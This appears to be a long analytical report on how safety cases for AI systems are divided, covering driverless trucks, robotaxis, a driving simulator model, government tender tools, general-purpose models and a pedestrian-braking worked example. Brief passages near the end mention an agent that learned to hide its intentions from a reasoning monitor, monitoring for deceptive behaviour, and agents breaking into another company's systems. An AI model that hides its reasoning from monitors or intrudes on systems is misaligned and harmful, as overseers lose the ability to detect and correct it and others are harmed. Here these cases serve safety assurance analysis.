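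P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

θ_A and θ_B measure how difficult each situation is for the two channels. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same situations tend to be difficult for both.

Suppose 1% of nurses' questions are difficult, and two models each get 10% of those wrong but answer everything else correctly. Each model is wrong once in 1,000 questions overall. Even if their errors on the difficult questions are independent, both are wrong with probability

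0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 questions, a hundred times as often as simple multiplication suggests.

Rushby and Littlewood found a case where multiplying is justified. One channel must be simple enough that engineers can plausibly claim it never fails. Let P_A be the failure rate of the complex channel, and P_B the probability that the claim of perfection is wrong. Whether the simple channel contains a flaw does not depend on which situation happens to arise, so the probability that both fail is at most about

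C + P_A × P_B

where C covers causes that could defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. Rushby's illustrative figures are 0.00001 for C and 0.001 for each of the others, which gives 0.000011. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared causes.

For the medicine assistant, the simple channel could be a program that compares each dose with the formulary. If the formulary contained an error, the model and the program might both accept a dangerous dose, so that possibility belongs in C. A second language model would be a poor choice for the simple channel because nobody could credibly claim that it never fails.

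Redundancy does not reduce false alarms if either channel can trigger one. In a hospital, a false alarm might delay an urgent medicine, so the safety case needs a separate claim about false alarms.

### A division that comes with a calculation

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how claims about test results, scope and data quality can add up. Their illustrative example is a learned component that looks for stop signs in images from a car. The claim is that the component misses a sign without giving a warning in less than 0.2% of cases. Their formula is

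p ≤ t(1 − o − d) + o(1 − c)

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the probability of missing a sign without a warning.
- t is the upper confidence limit on the failure rate in tests.
- o is the share of use outside the intended scope, which is public streets in Germany.
- d is the share of failures within that scope that the component detects.
- c is the share of use outside the scope that the car detects.

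The formula works because it covers every case. The car is either inside or outside the intended scope, and in each case it either detects the problem or doesn't. Strictly, the first bracket should be (1 − o)(1 − d), but the difference is negligible when o is small.

Incorrect labels can hide failures in the tests. Kläs and colleagues allow for this by adding the share of wrong labels to the measured failure rate. The table shows how each addition changes the highest test limit that would still support the claim.

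| What the argument includes | Highest acceptable test limit |
|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.20% |
| Also, 0.05% of use is outside the scope | 0.15% |
| Also, the component detects at least 30% of its failures | 0.21% |
| Also, the car detects 49.5% of use outside the scope, by checking its location | 0.25% |
| Also, 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

Some of the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. Kläs and colleagues assume that the component fails every time it is used outside its scope, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside it. They also assume that every wrong label hides a real failure.

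The result also assumes that the test images are new to the model and representative of German streets, that experts do not underestimate how often drivers will leave the intended scope, and that the rest of the car responds safely to warnings. If any of these assumptions is false, the result could be too optimistic. Kläs and colleagues quantify only labelling errors and leave the other problems with data quality as claims that need support.

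The confidence level also needs a small correction. The limits on the test failure rate and the detection rate each have 99.99% confidence, and the paper gives the same figure for the combined result. But each limit has a 0.01% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 0.02%, so the method guarantees only 99.98% confidence in the combined result.

Accuracy, data quality and the detection of unusual inputs are separate attributes, but here they support a safety claim because the formula connects each of them to the same dangerous event. The claim covers only that event, and not, for example, a car that brakes suddenly for a stop sign that isn't there.

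### Finding interactions between attributes

Most attributes have no such formula, so engineers look for interactions by reviewing the design. *ATAM: Method for Architecture Evaluation* (Kazman, Klein and Clements, 2000) describes one way to do this, the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM). Stakeholders write and rank scenarios, and the architect explains how the design handles the most important ones. The reviewers look for *sensitivity points*, design decisions that strongly affect an attribute, and *trade-off points*, decisions that affect several. For example, stronger encryption may improve security but slow the system.

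How long the medicine assistant keeps a patient's weight in memory is a trade-off point between speed and giving the right dose. An ATAM review could find it if someone proposed a scenario in which a nurse switches patients. ATAM produces a list of risks but doesn't prove that the list is complete, and people must still decide which trade-offs are acceptable.

*Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems* (Warg and Skoglund, 2019) includes interactions between attributes in the safety case itself. Each attribute has its own module, and separate "interplay" modules cover the interactions. These interactions continue into the more detailed levels of the design.

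They apply the patterns to a satellite positioning device for a hypothetical motorway autopilot. One safety goal is that the autopilot can start only on certified roads. If an attacker could fake the car's position, the autopilot might start on an uncertified road, so the safety goal depends on a security goal of preventing faked positions. An author who wrote the safety and security arguments separately could easily overlook this connection.

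The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of attributes. Safety, security and availability form three pairs, but the 30 attributes that Lewis and colleagues list for learned components would form 435, not counting groups of three or more. Warg and Skoglund require authors to cover all relevant combinations, but people must judge which are relevant. The patterns also do not specify how to settle a trade-off, such as a security check that makes the autopilot less available. The case study shows that the structure can represent a dependency, but it does not test whether using the structure helps authors find more dependencies.

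### One system divided in two ways

Im and colleagues analysed a travel assistant that plans routes and can run on a handheld device. A workshop chose performance and modifiability as the assistant's most important attributes, but the hazard analysis found that the assistant could send users somewhere dangerous because of outdated geographic information, reveal private data that someone could use to harm them, or distract them while they are driving.

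The table compares what the two ways of dividing the safety case would probably find.

| Problem | Division by attribute | Division by hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Old information leads the user into danger | Misses it if the accuracy test uses the same old information | Finds it |
| A stranger obtains the user's address | Finds it under confidentiality | Finds it |
| A driver looks away to enter a destination | Misses it if the usability test takes place at a desk | Finds it |
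| Logging in to protect private data distracts the driver | Misses it if the author tests each attribute separately | Misses it if the author treats each hazard separately |
| The software becomes difficult to repair | Finds it under modifiability | May miss it, because the harm comes later |
| The assistant causes a kind of harm that nobody listed | May find it if an attribute prompts the right question | Misses it |

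Im and colleagues added a login to protect private data, which made the assistant harder to use. They then added spoken output to improve usability, and judged that the revised design satisfied both safety scenarios. But they do not report measuring how long drivers looked at the screen. Spoken output could also reveal a private address to other people in the car, so anyone writing a safety case would need to check confidentiality again.

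Dividing the top level of a safety case by hazard works better than dividing it by attribute, because each branch then concerns a way people could be harmed. The argument still needs a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete and that combinations of hazards are covered. The attributes remain useful as a checklist for finding missing hazards and as lower-level claims about how the system controls the known ones.

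### Can Assurance 2.0 repair a division by attribute?

Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to justify each step deductively and then search for defeaters until they are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. This method does not rely on multiplying probabilities to establish safety. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it challenges and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. The author can show that the defeater is wrong, change the argument or the system, or accept the doubt if its risk is negligible.

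*Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier manifesto, recommends that confidence reflect the number and severity of the defeaters the author has dealt with. A simpler method only counts them, so an author who has resolved nine out of ten records "9|10". Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, point out that this method does not define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The unresolved defeater could also be the most important.

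The search for defeaters would help with the medicine assistant. If a reviewer asked what happens when a nurse switches patients, the author could add a claim that the assistant checks the patient's identity before using a stored weight. But the author would also need a side-claim that the listed attributes, alone and in combination, prevent every kind of serious harm. To support it, the author would have to identify the hazards and show how the attributes control each one. The argument would be clearer with those hazards at the top.

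Assurance 2.0 therefore shows what is wrong with dividing by attribute, but the fix is mostly a hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the side-claim about hazards with evidence that people diligently used an accepted method of hazard analysis. This is sensible evidence, but a diligent team can still miss a hazard. The argument is deductive only if the reader accepts that the list of hazards is complete.

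This is a bigger problem for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby's paper mainly addresses conventional systems, and they expect a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody has that for a large learned component. Barrett and colleagues encountered a related difficulty with new kinds of cyberattack. Nobody can test a model for attacks nobody has imagined, so the safety case relies on monitoring after release. But monitoring might miss such an attack, and to accept that doubt, the safety case's author must estimate the risk of something unknown. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more. For the hospital, that could mean arguing that staff can detect and treat an overdose in time, whatever caused it.

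## How have safety cases for AI systems in use been divided?

Developers and researchers have divided AI safety cases by system property, hazard, function, life-cycle stage, and the reason for expecting no harm. Driverless trucks and robotaxis provide the best evidence, because companies run them as commercial services. Most of the other published cases are templates or worked examples, so nobody yet knows how well they would work in use.

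### Aurora's five properties

Among safety cases for AI systems in use, Aurora's comes closest to a division by attribute. Aurora is a US company whose self-driving system, the Aurora Driver, operates heavy trucks. On its website, Aurora's main claim is that its self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five claims support this one, and their wording dates from January 2023. The table also gives the number of claims under each heading, from slides by Aurora (2024).

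| Heading | Claim | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | 239 |
| Fail-safe | The vehicle is acceptably safe when faults and failures occur | 45 |
| Continuously improving | The company evaluates and resolves every identified issue that poses an unreasonable risk | 57 |
| Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe despite foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | 79 |
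| Trustworthy | The self-driving enterprise is trustworthy | 40 |

Three of the claims have the form "the vehicle is acceptably safe in certain circumstances", so those branches are still about safety, even though the headings sound like quality attributes. This avoids the problem with the medicine assistant, whose attribute claims could all be true while it harmed a child.

The main claim follows only if the circumstances cover everything a truck might meet, including combinations of problems. For example, a camera might fail just as another driver swerves into the lane, and testing each problem alone would not show whether the truck could handle both at once.

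The other two claims concern the company, and 97 of the 460 claims fall under them. Hawkins would probably put most of the 97 in a confidence or operational argument. One example from Aurora is that the company measures safety performance indicators and uses them to monitor safety. The evidence for a claim may be a test result, a peer review, an audit or an assessment. The claim about continuous improvement covers only issues that someone has identified, so it cannot make up for a hazard that everyone missed.

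### Where hazards and design come in

Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* explains the five headings as a way to cover the breadth of the main claim. Hazards appear at a lower level of the safety case. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a hazard analysis that considers design weaknesses, performance limits, misuse and faults. Engineers use it to write safety requirements and then test whether the truck meets them.

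Part of this analysis sorts driving situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the truck can handle them safely. Icy roads are a known danger, so Aurora keeps its trucks off them. Aurora's example of an unknown danger is a truck carrying a windmill blade, if the developers had never considered that possibility. They could discover such a case through brainstorming, simulation or road tests, and any they don't discover remain part of the risk.

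The company selects claims from its general framework for each use. The safety case for trucks with a human operator includes claims about the operator's training and ability to take control. The company drops these claims and adds others for driverless trucks.

At least one design choice also affected what the company could argue. The Aurora Driver's planning software learns from expert drivers, but within fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights. Aurora (2025) says this arrangement played a critical role in completing the safety case, because it lets engineers examine and validate the system's decisions. This resembles the Virginia team's practice of choosing a design partly for the evidence it will provide. But a rule about red lights works only if the perception software, which is also partly learned, recognises the light, so the safety case still needs statistical evidence about that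 recognition.

### How Aurora closed its case

Aurora calls a claim "closed" when the evidence for it is sufficient. Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* describes four steps:

1. The team defines what would satisfy the claim.
2. Teams across the company gather evidence.
3. Employees called Safety Case Leads assess the evidence and can demand more.
4. The claim closes when the evidence meets the definition.

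The first step does much the same job as a response measure.

Aurora reported that its measure of progress towards closing the whole case had reached 97% at the end of October 2024. Such a figure is hard to interpret because it doesn't show which claims are still open. In a case with 460 equally weighted claims, 97% would leave about 14 open, and these could concern paperwork or brakes. Kodiak, another driverless-truck company, reported that its safety case for long-haul driving was 93% complete in September 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), and planned to start commercial operations by the end of the year.

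Much of Aurora's evidence comes from simulation, because dangerous situations are rare on real roads and risky to stage. In one exercise, the company simulated fatal crashes that happened on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022 and involved human-driven heavy trucks. In 29 of them, the Aurora Driver could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and it avoided all 29.

This is useful evidence about mistakes that human drivers make. But even if the 29 crashes were a random sample and the simulations were perfect, by the rule of three, a failure rate of about 10% in such situations could not be ruled out. The exercise also cannot reveal crashes that only a machine would cause, since every crash in the sample began with a human driver.

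People inside Aurora decide whether its safety case is good enough. Future Transport News' *The Lifecycle of a Safety Case at Aurora* describes a board of senior leaders and executives that can approve a case, attach conditions or postpone operations. Company leaders, including the chief executive, then decide whether to launch. Aurora briefed three federal agencies and several Texas authorities beforehand, but these briefings did not constitute approval. Axios' *Aurora offers an open book test for self-driving cars* (2021) explained that companies would decide for themselves when their vehicles were safe enough unless Congress acted.

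### The outcome and what outsiders can check

Aurora closed its safety case and began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston around the start of May 2025. By October, its trucks had driven more than 100,000 miles without a driver, and Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports no collisions "attributed" to the Aurora Driver. By the rule of three, this supports an upper limit of about one such collision per 33,000 miles. Fatal crashes are far rarer than that even among human drivers, so the record provides almost no evidence about how often the trucks would have them. The count also depends on how Aurora decides who caused a collision.

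Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) announces a new fleet of trucks that will be able to run without the observer a business partner had requested as an extra precaution. Aurora has since closed safety cases for several product releases, according to its *Guiding the Industry*.

In 2021, Aurora argued for publishing its safety claims with detailed evidence for each. It has published the top four levels of claims and a report of more than 70 pages on its methods, with selected results. A limited search found no public copy of the evidence for the individual claims. Outsiders can therefore see how the company divided the argument but cannot check most of it.

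### Waymo starts from risk

Waymo runs a robotaxi service in several US cities. The main goal of its safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how the car industry's standards define safety. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Schnelle (2023), who work at Waymo, explain that the company divides this goal into layers. The risk assessment in Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) covers architectural, behavioural and operational hazards. A failed sensor would be an architectural hazard, turning across a cyclist's path would be a behavioural one, and leaving a passenger somewhere dangerous would be an operational one.

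Waymo uses a separate set of twelve criteria, set out in *Safe to Deploy* (2025), to decide whether a system is ready. They cover, among other things, whether the system meets its requirements and performs well enough. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, treats this decision as an assessment of the risk that remains before a new deployment. Performance measures seem more useful in this role than as the main branches of an argument, because a bad score can stop a release even though a good one does not have to prove that the car is safe.

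Before release, risk estimates come from testing in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. Service records then have to confirm those estimates for the same operating conditions. Waymo should have plenty of such records. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day.

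Ride counts measure how much people use the service, not how safe it is. A safety comparison needs crash rates for Waymo and for human drivers on similar roads, and those rates depend on which miles are counted. According to Hubbard, nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Suppose two passengers were injured over a million miles, half of them driven without a passenger. The rate would be two injuries per million miles driven but four per million miles with a passenger on board. The lower figure would make riding in the car look twice as safe as it was. Injury rates for pedestrians should include all the miles, because an empty car can hit them too.

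### SimLingo is divided by function

Some newer driving systems accept spoken or written instructions. They use *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and words as input and produce driving actions, often with an explanation. This creates an unusual hazard, because a passenger might tell the car to reverse and the car might do so even though someone is standing behind it.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built a safety case for one such research system, SimLingo. They began with a hazard analysis that lists five functions, including interpreting the camera images, reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. It also lists nine driving situations, such as changing lanes and reversing. For each situation, they considered what would happen if a function failed, and rated how severe, likely and controllable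 the result would be. They then set a safety goal for each of the most important hazards.

The main claim in Yu and colleagues' safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. They divide this claim by the system's functions, although the hazard analysis came first. Two of the resulting claims are that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions and that it accepts safe ones. They divide both of these by driving situation.

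The safety case includes the claim about accepting safe instructions partly because SimLingo would otherwise collect penalty points in the simulator. The claim also matters for safety, because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the claim about dangerous ones but would ignore a passenger who told it to stop.

Whether an instruction is safe depends on the circumstances. For example, "overtake" may be safe on an empty road but fatal before a blind bend. Yu and colleagues conclude that someone must explicitly label instructions as safe or dangerous. Test results will therefore measure agreement with the labels, as they do for a component that detects people.

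The final part of their procedure is its weakest. For each of the lowest-level claims, the author searches the system's existing documents for suitable evidence. Yu and colleagues expect the claims to expose missing safety requirements, but the procedure has no step for handling evidence that contradicts a claim, so an author who followed it literally would look only for support.

The case covers a car with a camera in CARLA, a driving simulator where vehicles and pedestrians move randomly. It shows that the patterns can organise an argument about instructions, but it cannot support a claim about real roads. The researchers report no trial in which the argument changed the system or influenced a decision to use it.

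### Arguing by comparison in public services

Governments also use AI for decisions that have no agreed right answer. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and developed reusable templates, which they apply to a government system for evaluating tenders (companies' bids for public contracts). They distinguish three types of claim, here with invented examples:

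| Type of claim | Example for tender evaluation |
|---|---|
| Safety stated directly, either absolutely or compared with something else | The system makes no more serious errors than the present process |
| Safety within defined limits | The system is safe to use for contracts below a certain value |
| Safety because the system's abilities are limited | The system can score bids but cannot award a contract |

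The types may overlap, and one safety case could include all three. The third is the easiest to check because ordinary access rules can prevent the system from awarding contracts.

The first is difficult because nobody knows for certain which bid is best. Experts disagree, and the government never finds out how the losing companies would have performed. Lee and colleagues instead argue that the new system is no worse than a *baseline*, such as the existing human process, using substitutes for the truth such as agreement among experts. They acknowledge that this makes the argument less deductive and more statistical. Such comparative arguments are also relatively uncommon. In their review, they link them directly to 9 studies, and arguments from layers of controls to 38.

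To illustrate the comparison with invented figures, suppose two expert panels independently assess 200 past tenders and choose different winners in 15% of them. On another 200 tenders, the AI system and a panel disagree in 17%. The department wants to claim that the AI disagrees with a panel at most five percentage points more often than another panel would.

The measured difference is two points, with a 90% confidence interval from about −4 to +8, so the data do not support the claim. If the rates stayed the same, the department would need a little over 800 tenders in each set.

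Even a successful comparison would leave some important questions open:

- The baseline may be bad. If the panels unfairly reject small companies and the AI learned from their decisions, the two could agree closely and both be unfair.
- The AI may repeat its mistakes. Different panels make somewhat different errors, but a single model could make the same error in every department that uses it.
- The government may use the system more. A process with the same error rate causes more harm in total if it makes ten times as many decisions.

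The safety case therefore needs a separate argument that the baseline was acceptable, and a limit on how widely the department will use the system.

Lee and colleagues want developers to start the safety case at the design stage, using their risk assessments, and to update it after each round of testing. They also propose having government bodies or accredited outsiders check each case and keeping the approved versions in a registry. Aurora's process has no comparable outside check.

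### The BIG argument starts with the whole system

Researchers at the University of York, including Habli and Hawkins, published the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument in 2025. Someone using it to write a safety case starts with the whole system, the people it affects and the setting in which they use it, and only then turns to the AI component. York has a separate process, AMLAS, for the component itself. The BIG argument is meant to work for anything from a narrow image classifier to a general-purpose model.

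For the medicine assistant, the argument would start with patients, nurses and pharmacists and the benefits and risks to each. The model's error rate would come later, as part of explaining how the hospital controls those risks. This order would make it easier to notice that a nurse might switch patients within ten minutes. According to Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, researchers proposed the BIG argument to take better account of ethical risks. Including ethical risks makes the case more complete but adds claims that depend on judgement, such as whether a benefit to one group justifies a risk to another.

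### General-purpose models are divided by the reason for safety

Developers of general-purpose models can rarely start from a particular setting, so many published arguments start with a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and give a reason not to expect the model to cause or assist it. Two common reasons are that the model lacks the necessary ability and that safeguards prevent people from misusing it.

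| Reason | Typical evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Tests of dangerous skills | Better prompts or tools bring out an ability that the tests missed, or a new version gains it |
| Safeguards are adequate | Attempts by testers to get round them, and plans for responding to misuse | Attackers find a new method, or steal the model and remove the safeguards |

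The template for cyberattack abilities from the UK's AI Security Institute uses the first reason. This keeps the case simple, because a model that could not help an attacker would need no further protection against that kind of misuse. But once a model gains the ability, the argument fails, and the developer has to replace that whole branch with an argument about safeguards, which needs different evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it would be hard to claim that a leading model lacks this ability.

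A safety case divided by hazard could keep the same main branches after such a change. For example, the claim "The risk of a cyberattack is sufficiently low" would stay, and only the support beneath it would change.

### What one company published about a model

Developers usually publish *system cards*, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, rather than full safety cases. Khuu and colleagues examined OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 to see what argument it contained. Two of them collected 74 claims from the card, inferred which requirements those claims addressed, and settled on a list of 22 requirements with a third expert.

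Twenty-nine claims supported the requirement about biological and chemical abilities, but only one supported the requirement that GPT-5 be fair. It makes sense to gather more evidence about a more dangerous ability, but without a stated list of requirements, readers cannot tell whether the thin coverage elsewhere was deliberate.

Some requirements for GPT-5 were too vague to test. One was "ongoing research" into signs of emotional dependency among users, which is an intention and sets no limit on the model's behaviour. At least six others only compared GPT-5 with earlier models, for example by requiring fewer false statements.

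That is also a comparison with a baseline, and repeating it adds another weakness. If each new version can be up to two percentage points worse than the last and still count as "on par", the model could become ten points worse over five updates without failing any comparison, so at some point the developer has to compare it with a fixed limit.

The researchers inferred these requirements after the model was finished, so OpenAI may have used different ones. Even so, an outsider should not have to reconstruct the requirements to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

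### A reworked example

Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that safety cases for advanced AI rely on tests of a finished model. More broadly, they argue that AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to the method's success in aviation and nuclear power. That justification fails if the AI versions leave out the practices behind that success.

One such practice is to first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and finally have a named person accept any remaining risk. Another is to treat the developer's organisation as part of the argument, as two branches of Aurora's case already do. Feakins and colleagues think training culture may matter more for powerful models, because people understand them less well, and they disagree with a suggestion that it matters only for less capable systems.

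Their own example begins with the claim that an advanced AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operating context. They divide it by hazardous event and then by stage of the life cycle:

| Stage | Controls on dangerous weapons information | Controls on deceptive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Remove dangerous material from the training data, then train the model not to reveal what it still knows | Train the model to reason faithfully, and examine its internal activity |
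| Deployment | Give the model written rules, and verify users' identities | Have another model oversee it |
| After deployment | Monitor its outputs | Monitor its reasoning for signs that it is unfaithful |

This clearly improves on a case built mostly on final tests, because a reader can connect each control to a hazard and to a decision by the developer. If the training data turned out to be poorly filtered, it would be obvious which claim was weakened.

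The example also includes a placeholder for an argument that the list of hazardous events is complete, but does not develop it. The main claim is absolute, although Feakins and colleagues accept elsewhere that some risk always remains. The claim would be easier to defend if it included a limit on that risk.

The evidence has a similar gap. Feakins and colleagues write "X%" where the results should go, which is reasonable in an illustration, but several entries would be insufficient even with a number. One is the percentage by which filtering reduces harmful outputs compared with earlier models. A 90% reduction leaves 1 harmful reply in 100 requests if the earlier model gave 1 in 10, but 1 in 10,000 if it gave 1 in 1,000. To support the claim that the risk is "sufficiently controlled", the safety case needs the remaining rate and a reason why it is acceptable.

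Dividing by stage can also hide interactions between stages. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues, for example, training with a penalty for suspicious reasoning taught an agent to hide its intentions. An author could truthfully report a successful training method under "development" and an accurate monitor under "after deployment", even though the training had made the monitor less useful. Feakins and colleagues warn against assessing stages separately and object to proposals for a standalone "pretraining safety case". Their example keeps the stages within a single case, but that case would still need a claim that the controls work together.

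### How the cases compare

The table describes each case by its first division and by the order in which the design and the argument developed.

| Case | First division | Further division | Did the design shape the argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Attribute in name, but mostly the circumstances in which the truck must be safe | More detailed claims, with hazards supplying safety requirements | Yes, and the need for evidence also favoured a design with fixed rules |
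| Waymo | Hazard | Not public in full | Unclear; the twelve criteria judge a system before deployment |
| SimLingo | Function | Type of instruction, then driving situation | Yes, but the argument came after the system was built |
| Tender-evaluation framework | Reason for safety, where the author argues by comparison | Depends on the template | The two should develop together |
| BIG argument | Whole system and its context | The AI component and its part in the risk | The two should develop together |
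| General-purpose models | Reason for safety | Usually the tests or safeguards that support it | Little; the argument mostly comes after development |
| Feakins and colleagues' example | Hazard | Life-cycle stage | It should, from before training onwards, but no developer has applied the example |

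## What does the loop produce for a pedestrian-braking system?

SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that stops a car when a pedestrian is in its path. It runs only in a driving simulator, and RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains it, warns on the *SMIRK* project page against using it in a real vehicle. It suits a trial of the design loop because Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), along with the code, images and test results.

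Applied to SMIRK, the loop produces 14 lowest-level claims. Eleven are verifiable, and the published results contradict three of those.

### How SMIRK works

SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. A radar tracks objects ahead. If an object is less than four seconds from a collision, assuming that neither it nor the car changes speed or direction, SMIRK takes the latest camera image.
2. The *pedestrian detector*, a neural network trained on labelled images, looks for a person in it.
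3. If the detector finds one, an *input check* examines the part of the image around the person. The check is a second neural network, trained to compress pictures and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects the detection if the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original.
4. Simple rules reject the physically impossible, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
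5. If nothing has rejected the detection, SMIRK brakes at full power.

After a rejection, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver and treats that object as a false alarm, whatever later images show.

The operating conditions are deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

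### The requirements and the results

SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can therefore fail by missing a pedestrian or by braking for no reason, which the developers call *ghost braking*. They set numerical limits for both and tested them on 208,884 simulated images:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the input check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
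| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector must also locate people to within 50 centimetres, and its worst error was 12.8 centimetres. The detector and the check must process ten images a second, or one every 100 milliseconds, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds. Under four further requirements, which have no numerical targets, the detector must work throughout the operating conditions and regardless of a person's pose, size or appearance.

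Without the input check, SMIRK has too many false detections. The check fixes this but causes repeated misses in too many sequences. Borg and colleagues report a pass on the sequences because their results table allows 3% to have repeated misses, but their requirement that 99% of sequences be free of them allows only 1%.

The totals used to calculate the published rates also include images without a pedestrian. Among images with a pedestrian, SMIRK detects 98.0% of pedestrians within 80 metres and misses 3.4% of those within 50 metres.

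The developers then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. In every one, SMIRK began to brake as soon as the radar signalled the danger, but it still hit two of the pedestrians, who had started only 15 and 20 metres from the car. It never braked in the 13 encounters with cones, cubes and other shapes. It also passed all 38 tests when the developers repeated them with small random changes.

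### The developers' own safety case

Borg and colleagues built their safety case with AMLAS, the University of York's process for assuring machine-learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each with a reusable argument pattern. Developers can return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem.

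| Stage | What the developers must justify | SMIRK's main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which of the system's safety requirements apply to the learned component | A hazard workshop and descriptions of the system and its surroundings |
| 2. Requirements | That measurable requirements on the model capture those safety requirements | A formal inspection by reviewers from several organisations |
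| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Automatic checks on images from 4,928 scenarios with people and 100 with shapes |
| 4. Learning | That the choice of model and the training were suitable | A development log and the developers' own tests |
| 5. Verification | That the model meets its requirements on data it has not seen | Tests led by engineers who had no part in developing the model |
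| 6. Deployment | That the requirements still hold inside the whole system | The simulated encounters and a log of known errors |

The stages call for 34 items of evidence and documentation. Even for one pedestrian on an empty road, the resulting safety case is large.

AMLAS is meant for models that learn from labelled examples. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, say their work is not primarily about large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the process to systems that learn by trial and error.

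The main claim in SMIRK's safety case is that the learned component, including the input check, meets its assigned safety requirements under the stated operating conditions. The argument assumes those requirements are the right ones and leaves the proof to a safety case for the whole car. That assumption matters because, as Hawkins and colleagues explain, developers generally can't measure risk directly on a model and have to translate it into measures such as a detection rate. The translation can be loose. For example, the 93% limit comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues checked by experiment that it was workable for SMIRK but did not derive it from a tolerable accident rate.

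### A constructed exercise: the first pass

The rest of this example is hypothetical. Borg and colleagues did not use Attribute-Driven Design, and some of the limits below are invented and marked as such.

The exercise starts with three scenarios based on the published requirements:

| Part | Missed pedestrian | Braking for no reason | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of stimulus | A pedestrian | An object that is not a person | The camera |
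| Stimulus | The radar reports a collision less than four seconds away | The same | An image unlike the training data |
| Environment | The stated operating conditions | The same | The same, except for whatever makes the image unfamiliar |
| Artifact | SMIRK | SMIRK | SMIRK |
| Response | It brakes at full power | It does not brake | It rejects the detection and leaves the braking to the driver |
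| Response measure | At most 7% of people missed within 50 m, and repeated misses in at most 1% of sequences | False detections in at most 0.1% of images | None published; the exercise uses 99% of such images rejected |

SMIRK's hazard workshop ranked ghost braking first. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) explains that a driver can still brake if SMIRK misses someone, but sudden braking may cause a car behind to crash into theirs. That ranking is reasonable for a real road, but SMIRK's operating conditions exclude all other traffic. The exercise therefore ranks the missed pedestrian first, ghost braking second and unfamiliar input third. All three stay in the safety case, and the ranking only determines which hazard takes priority when they conflict.

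For missed pedestrians, the natural tactic is to try again with the next image. For ghost braking, the architect can require the radar and camera to agree, and can add the physical rules and the input check. The input check also deals with unfamiliar images.

These tactics conflict. A person four seconds away will appear in about 40 images before a collision, so a detector that misses them once has many more chances to detect them. But SMIRK's rejections are permanent, so if the input check wrongly rejects the person once, later images can't correct the mistake. The limit on sequences counts a single miss in five images as harmless, which is wrong when the input check caused the miss.

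Since missed pedestrians rank first, the exercise changes the design so that the input check evaluates each new image afresh. This would probably save some people whom SMIRK now ignores, but it could also cause more ghost braking. An architect can't calculate how much more, so the developers would have to build and test the change.

**Responsibilities.** The architect then gives each element its part in each scenario. The braking logic here includes the radar calculations and the physical rules.

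| Element | Missed pedestrian | Braking for no reason | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Finds the person | Ignores other objects | None |
| Input check | Does not reject the person | Rejects objects that fool the detector | Rejects the detection |
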